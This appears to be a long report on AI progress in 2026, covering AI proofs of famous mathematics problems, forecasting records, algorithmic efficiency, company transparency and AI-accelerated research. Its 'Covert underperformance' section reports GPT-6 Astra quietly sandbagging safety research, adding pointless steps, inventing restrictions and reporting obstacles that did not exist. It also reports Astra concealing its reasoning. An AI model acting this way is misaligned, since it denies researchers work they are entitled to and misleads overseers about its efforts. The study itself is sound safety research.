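In the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it. Under the Jacobian conjecture, if a polynomial formula that turns one set of numbers into another passes a certain test based on its derivatives, another polynomial formula will always reverse it. Anthropic's team disproved this, as RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* mentions, by finding a formula that passes the test but has no such reverse. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem about the limits of efficient computation. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of it on the same day, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted on his blog.

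The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is the claim that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, and proving it shows how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

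Step-by-step checking helps explain how steady improvement can lead to such abrupt success. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps, a model can try each step 20 times, and a checker identifies the correct attempts. If each try has a chance *p* of success, the chance of getting one step right within 20 tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>, and the model must get all 1,000 steps right.

| Success on one try | Whole proof |
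|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 40% | 96% |

Doubling a modest success rate takes the whole proof from practically impossible to almost certain. Without a checker, even a model that got each step right 99 percent of the time would complete the proof only once in about 23,000 attempts. The exact figures mean little, because real proofs aren't lists of independent steps and finding a promising route is often the hardest part. But the effect should be strongest in fields where a computer can check the work.

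Developers' decisions can also make progress look more sudden. In August, an unreleased Claude model produced 31 million tokens while working on the Riemann hypothesis. Three or four weeks later, OpenAI used about ten thousand agents (AI models that work on their own with tools) on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many. Both token counts come from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026). AI may have solved some problems in 2026 because a company finally decided to devote that much computation to them.

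Companies also choose when to publish. In September, OpenAI said its model had resolved more than 100 further problems but didn't release the solutions. In October it published 706 significant results at once, an event mathematicians call "The Drop". A graph of solved problems by publication date would show a large jump in October, though the model must have solved them over a longer period.

### Which precursors were visible

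Partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis can be measured by the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the critical line. That share rose from about 34 percent in 1974 to about 42 percent in 2020. In August 2026 Claude raised it to more than 66 percent, after an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked it to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude began with more than 600 ideas and gave parts of the work to about sixty other agents. At the earlier rate of 0.17 points a year, this 24-point gain would have taken about 138 years instead of six. By AI Impacts' method that is a jump of about 130 years, although the trend is based on very few results.

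A mathematician watching that measure would have had three months' notice that something had changed. But the measure doesn't show how far away a full proof is. Even a proof that the share is 100 percent would allow exceptions, as long as they became rarer and rarer among the larger zeros, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false.

A closer precursor came on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker hypothesis, the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edges of the strip that contains them, but they need not all lie on its central line. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls this proof a colossal shock but says that it used many ideas people had already toyed with. He found the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more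 shocking", and his first impression was that its methods were completely different.

Alpöge's announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, nevertheless describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov that settled a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument relied on a kind of repetition that is hard to find among whole numbers, and Claude suggested a way to imitate it. Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof runs from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November, so the result came about six weeks after the last big public precursor.

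The Navier–Stokes result also had clear precedents. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to make this happen by pushing the fluid with an irregular force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, spent about a year extending this approach with the help of AI models. They posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI announced its result. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says that his prompts had no influence on the result. Either way, specialists could have seen that the problem was getting closer to a solution.

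Whether that problem counts as solved depends partly on which version is meant, so even in mathematics "solved" can be a matter of degree. According to Scientific American, OpenAI solved the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute had written it, but many experts had imagined a version with no outside force, which the method may not be able to solve. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

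No comparable warning preceded the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A counterexample either works or it doesn't, so a formula that nearly works isn't a partial result. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the formula was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The unit distance result two months earlier was at best a general sign that AI models could now find such counterexamples.

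Judging the models by the problems they solved in the spring and summer could exaggerate how capable they are, because there are thousands of open problems and AI will naturally solve the ones that happen to suit it. This objection is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named for decades as the problem that would show AI had become extraordinarily capable.

### What forecasters had expected

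Most forecasters expected far slower progress than occurred. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate past predictions) about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that include the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. According to Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, both groups gave a median chance of about 20 percent that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2030.

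The rules of the question may have lowered that number. A problem counted as solved only once the Clay Institute recognized the solution, which takes at least two years after publication, and the only earlier solution had waited seven. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom Reynolds interviewed, therefore gave almost no chance for 2027 but a 40 percent chance for 2030. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A different company solved one a few months later than Hassabis had suggested.

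Later forecasts are harder to excuse. In July 2026, the expected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s, and it had moved only to 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't update their predictions regularly, so an up-to-date figure would have been somewhat earlier. But Tao suggested 2050 only 35 days before the proof, when the quasi-Riemann result was already public. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That forecast is the easiest of the three to defend, because events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen.

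A few people's predictions were much closer. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk wrote a fictional account in which it was proved on 21 November, the day the checkers confirmed the real proof. The matching date was luck, but expecting a proof that year was evidently less absurd than most forecasters believed.

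Forecasts of benchmark scores have a better record, though not a consistently good one. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says its survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. However, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says both its groups had underestimated progress on three older tests, including MMLU. On FrontierMath, the experts Bengio and colleagues cite gave even odds that AI would score 55 percent on undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 87 percent on three tiers that start at about that level and get harder.

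People were therefore surprised by the Riemann proof partly because they had underestimated the trend. The rest of their surprise probably arose because it is hard to convert a score into a chance of solving one particular problem. Forecasters had no record of partial successes to extrapolate from, and some relied on how long humans had failed to solve the problem. Mayland himself warned that this might be a poor guide, because some things that are very hard for people are easy for computers. The companies' own researchers had an advantage because they could see what unreleased models were doing.

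Within a week of the proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thinks the old estimate was too low but the change was an overreaction. A success on one famous problem is good evidence that the models have improved, but it doesn't show how difficult the next problem is.

### When only complete success counts

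Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the choice of score can make steady improvement look like a leap. The leap can still matter in practice. Someone who needs ten correct parts can't use an answer with nine, so for them the ability does arrive when accuracy on each part goes from 0.8 to 0.95. A translator who corrects a model's drafts benefits from every improvement, and would see the same model progress gradually.

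The Riemann hypothesis had this kind of practical threshold. Mathematicians had proved many theorems on the assumption that it was true. Those theorems remained conditional as the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line rose from 42 to 66 percent. They all became unconditional at once when Alpöge and Claude completed the proof.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful tasks. If breaking into a computer network takes ten steps, testers who record only complete break-ins would see success go from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent over three models. Testers who score each step would see it go from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, and would know the models were close while complete break-ins were still rare. Partial scores therefore give better warning, while the rate of complete success better measures the harm a model can already do. Partial scores require someone to divide the task into steps beforehand,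 which nobody managed to do for the Jacobian conjecture.

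## How machine-learning advances are made, shared and explained

The AI models that proved new theorems in 2026 are neural networks, which researchers have been building since the 1950s. A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, which learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights, and researchers had no good way to train several layers at once.

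Backpropagation gave them one. It starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

*L* is the error and *η* sets the size of the step. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published a general method for computing such derivatives in 1970, using the chain rule, which dates from the seventeenth century. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular for neural networks in 1986.

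### From translation to reasoning

Early language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary of what came before. The summary tends to lose early words. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published an improved version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which controls what the summary keeps and drops.

By 2014 researchers were translating sentences with a pair of recurrent networks. One squeezed the original sentence into a fixed list of numbers, and the other wrote the translation from that list. Long sentences came out badly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets the writing network look back at every word of the original and give each one a weight:

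$$\text{weight of word } j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is a score for how relevant word *j* is, and the network learns to calculate it. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67, 24 and 9 percent. Attention was a small addition to a design that already worked.

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. The result, the transformer, can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits modern chips. It beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by about two points on a 100-point scale, a solid gain on one task. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, was a transformer with 117 million parameters that learned to predict text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used largely the same design, with 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters.

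Reasoning models also combine older techniques. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that worked examples in the prompt raised one model's score on school word problems from 18 to 57 percent. The reinforcement learning goes back at least to a method Ronald Williams published in 1992, and OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to fit language models to human ratings. Combining it with step-by-step answers required few new techniques, yet it brought the nine-month jump that Epoch AI measured in 2024. The transformer changed model design more, but its first results were less dramatic.

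### How much comes from better methods

Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how much less from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from DeepMind's scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its parameters *N* and its training tokens *D*. They then assumed that new methods make both numbers count for more every year:

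$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date. Training computation is roughly 6*ND*, so better methods raise the effective computation at a rate of *g<sub>N</sub>* + *g<sub>D</sub>* a year. In the best fit, the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues estimate that methods improved about as much between 2014 and 2023 as 22,000 times more computation would have done, while actual computation grew about a million-fold. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to scale. Their estimate of the gain from methods is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the time methods took to halve the computation needed for a given performance runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, halving every 4.5 months gives a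 17 million-fold gain, and halving every 14.3 months gives a 190-fold gain.

The calculation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the study's researchers, says that this is clearly false and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Other estimates are similar but also have problems. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this kind of estimate rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The Epoch AI newsletter's guess is tenfold, with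 an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, because it tries to include reasoning training.

### Removing one innovation at a time

None of these estimates identifies the methods responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those methods by ablation, which means removing one component from a system and measuring how much worse the system performs. They trained a small modern transformer until its loss fell to a fixed level. Then they replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach that level. If it needed 1.5 times as much, the newer component had a gain of 1.5.

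Nearly all the gains were below 2, and some were negligible. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9, presumably because some of the changes fix the same weakness.

A gain of eight is a very long way from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only in large models, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−a</sup> for LSTMs and *C*<sup>−b</sup> for transformers, where *C* is computation and *b* is larger than *a*. An LSTM trained with computation *C* then needs *f*(*C*) times as much as an equally good transformer:

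$$f(C) = k\,C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

The constant *k* depends on where the two curves start. If *a* is 0.8 times *b*, a hundred times more computation makes the transformer's advantage 2.5 times larger, and a million times more makes it 16 times larger. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

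The other gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any extra computation for larger models. Under their formula, a developer with a hundred times more computation would make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much data. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that, for the same increase, both should grow about tenfold. The OpenAI team was wrong partly because it had studied small models.

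The table gives the estimated gains at the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023. The gains multiply, so each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The estimate of 352 is a bold extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation the estimate assumes. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale up transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46, but under their formula the advantage could hardly grow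 with scale. The direct experiments are better evidence that it does grow, though how far is still a guess.

If the transformer's advantage does keep growing with computation, one large invention can produce most of a smooth rise in measured efficiency. The transformer became more valuable each year because developers bought more computation, and Ho's method would count that as a steady supply of new ideas. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Some transformers use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs as budgets rise, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

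Better data could account for much of the progress too. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that improvements in data have mattered far more than most changes to methods, and that the main exception is reinforcement learning with answers a program can check. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is one example of better data. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training computation, not counting what was used to train the larger model. Ho's analysis counts better data as better methods, and Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data, so neither study shows how much data contributed.

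In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how a model's score on a hard multiple-choice test depended on its training computation, release period and developer. Ten times more computation would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. At the frontier, computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best late model used almost 5,000 times as much computation as the best early one, while methods shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

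This can be reconciled with Gundlach's result. Nearly all of these models were transformers, so whatever the transformer gains from scale appears as an effect of computation. The study also calculates computation from parameters and training tokens, and its data end in early 2025, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

Methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the computation needed for a modest score fell fiftyfold. Some companies were also consistently more efficient than others, an advantage Mertens and colleagues call their "secret sauce". But the calculation doesn't show whether a company's advantage is actually secret. Microsoft ranked among the most efficient developers, and it had openly described how it trained its small Phi models on synthetic, textbook-like data.

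### What companies publish

Google published the transformer's design and code in 2017. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI disclosed the model's size and the mix of texts used to train it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, design, training data and the amount of computation used in training, citing competition and safety. Anthropic likewise did not publish the research behind Claude Mythos Preview.

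The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored companies on 100 kinds of disclosure since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares its three editions.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

These averages are not strictly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and much of that year's rise came from facts that companies first disclosed in response. In 2025 they changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The added companies can't explain the whole fall, because six companies that appeared in both years dropped by an average of 15.5 points. Harder questions might explain some of it. At least one company, AI21 Labs, did become more secretive, disclosing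 its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index measures technical secrecy only roughly, because it also covers matters such as user policies and economic impact. But companies disclosed least about their training data, their computation and how people use their models. A rival would most want to know about the data and computation. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) adds that developers of notable models rarely release their training code. AI companies mostly publish how well their models perform, whereas nineteenth-century Cornish mines published the designs of their engines as well as their duty, the work done per bushel of coal.

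### What still spreads

Some companies release a model's weights, so that anyone can download the model, study it and train it further, but they do not necessarily share how they made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but they averaged only 30 on the transparency index.

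Even so, rivals catch up quickly. Mozilla puts the average lag between the best closed models and the best open ones at about four months. DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning but had not explained how. Even without that explanation, it was valuable for rivals to know that the approach worked. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement-learning procedure in February 2024, before o1-preview, so this was partly simultaneous invention.

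A small laboratory may still have trouble using what others publish. If the best methods are clearly better only at large scale, they will look ordinary in small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some might even look harmful. A company that can afford large experiments can then learn which published ideas are worth using, and it doesn't have to publish what it learns.

### The argument over alchemy

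In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at machine learning's main conference that the field had become alchemy. He said this was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that govern health care. Synced (2017) reported the dispute that followed. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which Rahimi wrote with his co-author Benjamin Recht, explains that they used the word to describe a way of working that produces practical results without much understanding, and didn't mean it as an insult.

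Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, took it as an insult anyway. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that engineers have nearly always built things before anyone could explain them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He thought demanding theory first was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove training would settle on a good answer, even though in practice it usually did.

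Rahimi answered in *Response to Yann LeCun* that more mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experts knew only from long practice. Ablation is roughly this kind of experiment.

LeCun was right that technology often advances before a theory explains it. The steam engine came before thermodynamics, although it relied on earlier physics of air pressure, and developers have improved language models enormously since 2017 without a complete theory. But his examples don't resolve Rahimi's worry about relying on systems that lack such a theory, because steam boilers kept exploding during the decades in which the engines improved.

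### What researchers can explain in 2026

Theory has made progress since the speech. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is emerging, and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". One promising approach is to study limits in which the mathematics becomes easier, such as a network with infinitely many units in each layer. Greg Yang and colleagues used this limit to work out how training settings should change as a network gets wider. In 2022 they found good settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferred them to one with 6.7 billion. The search used 7 percent as much compute as training the large model once.

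Researchers can also predict a good deal that they can't explain. They use scaling laws to forecast a model's loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best benchmark score a model can reach with a given amount of training computation. Cornish engineers predicted the duty of new engines in much the same way.

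Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a particular model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares this research to biology, and learning mechanics to physics. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is evidence of a mechanism because the researchers changed one part and correctly predicted the result. However, their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

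They also found that a model's description of its own reasoning can be wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, as schools teach. But inside the model, one pathway had estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit.

It isn't clear that understanding is catching up with the models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that working out exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) also reports that Astra was more likely to conceal or disguise its reasoning, though it couldn't yet do so consistently on harder problems.

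### Covert underperformance

By then OpenAI had an example of behaviour it couldn't explain. From 20 August its researchers noticed Astra adding pointless preliminary steps to safety research, giving up on solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project to test whether models sabotage work was stuck for days with Astra, then went quickly with another model. OpenAI published its findings in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

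OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks to test this. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, both tasks in a pair used the same code, but the names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme for safety tasks and 16 percent for capabilities tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two.

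The researchers then removed successive groups of attempts to see which ones accounted for the gap.

| Attempts removed | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those with a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those with any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt therefore accompanied most of the underperformance, but it may not have caused it. Something else about the tasks could have caused both, such as a resemblance to requests the model had learned to refuse. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits OpenAI's preferred explanation that Astra was too cautious. The researchers found no sign of a plan to obstruct safety research in Astra's recorded reasoning, but they couldn't rule out unrecorded motives.

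Researchers had some success tracing the behaviour to training. The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to six points. In some tests, one of the programs that scored Astra's attempts gave more credit for quietly doing less than for refusing openly or finishing the job. One set of training examples made the model more likely to invent restrictions, and the gap disappeared when researchers subtracted that set's effect from the final weights. But further experiments didn't show that either the scoring program or the examples alone had caused the problem, and this kind of subtraction isn't a normal part of training.

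OpenAI could run more experiments in two months than investigators of boiler explosions ran in years, but it still didn't find the exact cause. In everyday use, only about one in 400 safety requests produced reasoning in which Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user, so someone reading a few dozen transcripts would probably have seen nothing wrong.

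## Evidence and models of AI speeding up its own research

Astra's poor work on safety research mattered to OpenAI partly because the company's researchers had begun handing many of their tasks to AI agents. If better models speed up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up again. This feedback loop could end gradual progress without any single jump.

Suppose each new model gains 10 points on some measure. The first takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The second then takes 9.6 months and the tenth about seven weeks. Each model arrives at most 2.4 months sooner than it would have at the previous model's pace, which hardly anyone would call a jump. Yet if nothing interrupted the pattern, an unlimited number of models would arrive within five years.

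New ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If each model took 20 percent longer than the last, the tenth would take more than five years by itself.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and staff numbers, and employee surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

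Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, the combined benchmark score. After October 2025 it rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways, and was 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

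METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause of the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 percent, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff said that AI mainly assisted people and did little research on its own.

Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19 percent slower, but they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those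 tools were much weaker than the ones Anthropic's staff use now.

A simple formula gives another check on the self-reports. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes it from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

Labour includes the work of people and AI, and compute means the computation researchers use for experiments. If compute stayed fixed, 12 times as much labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take only 3.5 times as much labour. So if the formula is roughly right, either the employees exaggerated or most of the company gained much less than those employees did.

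Tadepalli uses the formula to dispute how much of the speed-up is due to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If labour and compute grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up. Multiplying that by METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent for AI itself, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. Compute's share matters because a loop that needs more chips in every round can't run much faster than companies can get chips.

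In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a cause other than a loop. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit later. If so, its models should keep improving at the new rate, whereas a strengthening loop should make them improve faster still. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, which would support the loop explanation.

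The shape of the acceleration is uncertain too. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well, but that a jump alone does not.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that revealing the causes would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR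 also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI published more detail about its own research, though no outside group checked it in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

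Success varied widely with the type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) supplies some of the figures.

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

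This variation makes the overall trend hard to interpret, as OpenAI acknowledges, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. For example, if they delegated only the first and last kinds of task in the table, increasing the share of monitoring from 10 to 40 percent would raise overall success from 30 to 47 percent even if the agents hadn't improved. The trend could also understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

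OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. For the newer model, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher thought people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue but had no confidence that this would last.

The agents' workload has grown much faster than OpenAI's measured progress. Agents now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. Yet OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's index since late 2024. That is only 17 percent faster, although the two indices and periods differ. If AI help were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI's progress would probably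 have accelerated more by now, though the agents' work may take time to show up in finished models.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam bases his argument that benchmarks exaggerate progress on this kind of internal data. He used ECI scores to estimate that the best models in September had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in real research work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

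OpenAI's published success rates can be used to roughly test the 12-minute figure. If we assume that the shorter tasks typically take 2.8 hours and the longer ones 5.7 hours, a logistic curve like METR's can be drawn through both rates for each month.

| Time horizon in OpenAI's research | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| At 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| At 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

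The October result at 80 percent is close to Naam's, so the agents do seem far less reliable at this work than their benchmark scores suggest. But his claim that they are improving much more slowly depends on the success rate he chose. At 50 percent, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is one doubling every five months, compared with about one every four months in the benchmark trend since 2023. The results at 80 percent are also less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

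The 26.7-hour figure is also uncertain because it is far above the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Some tasks that researchers hand over may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15 percent are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall.

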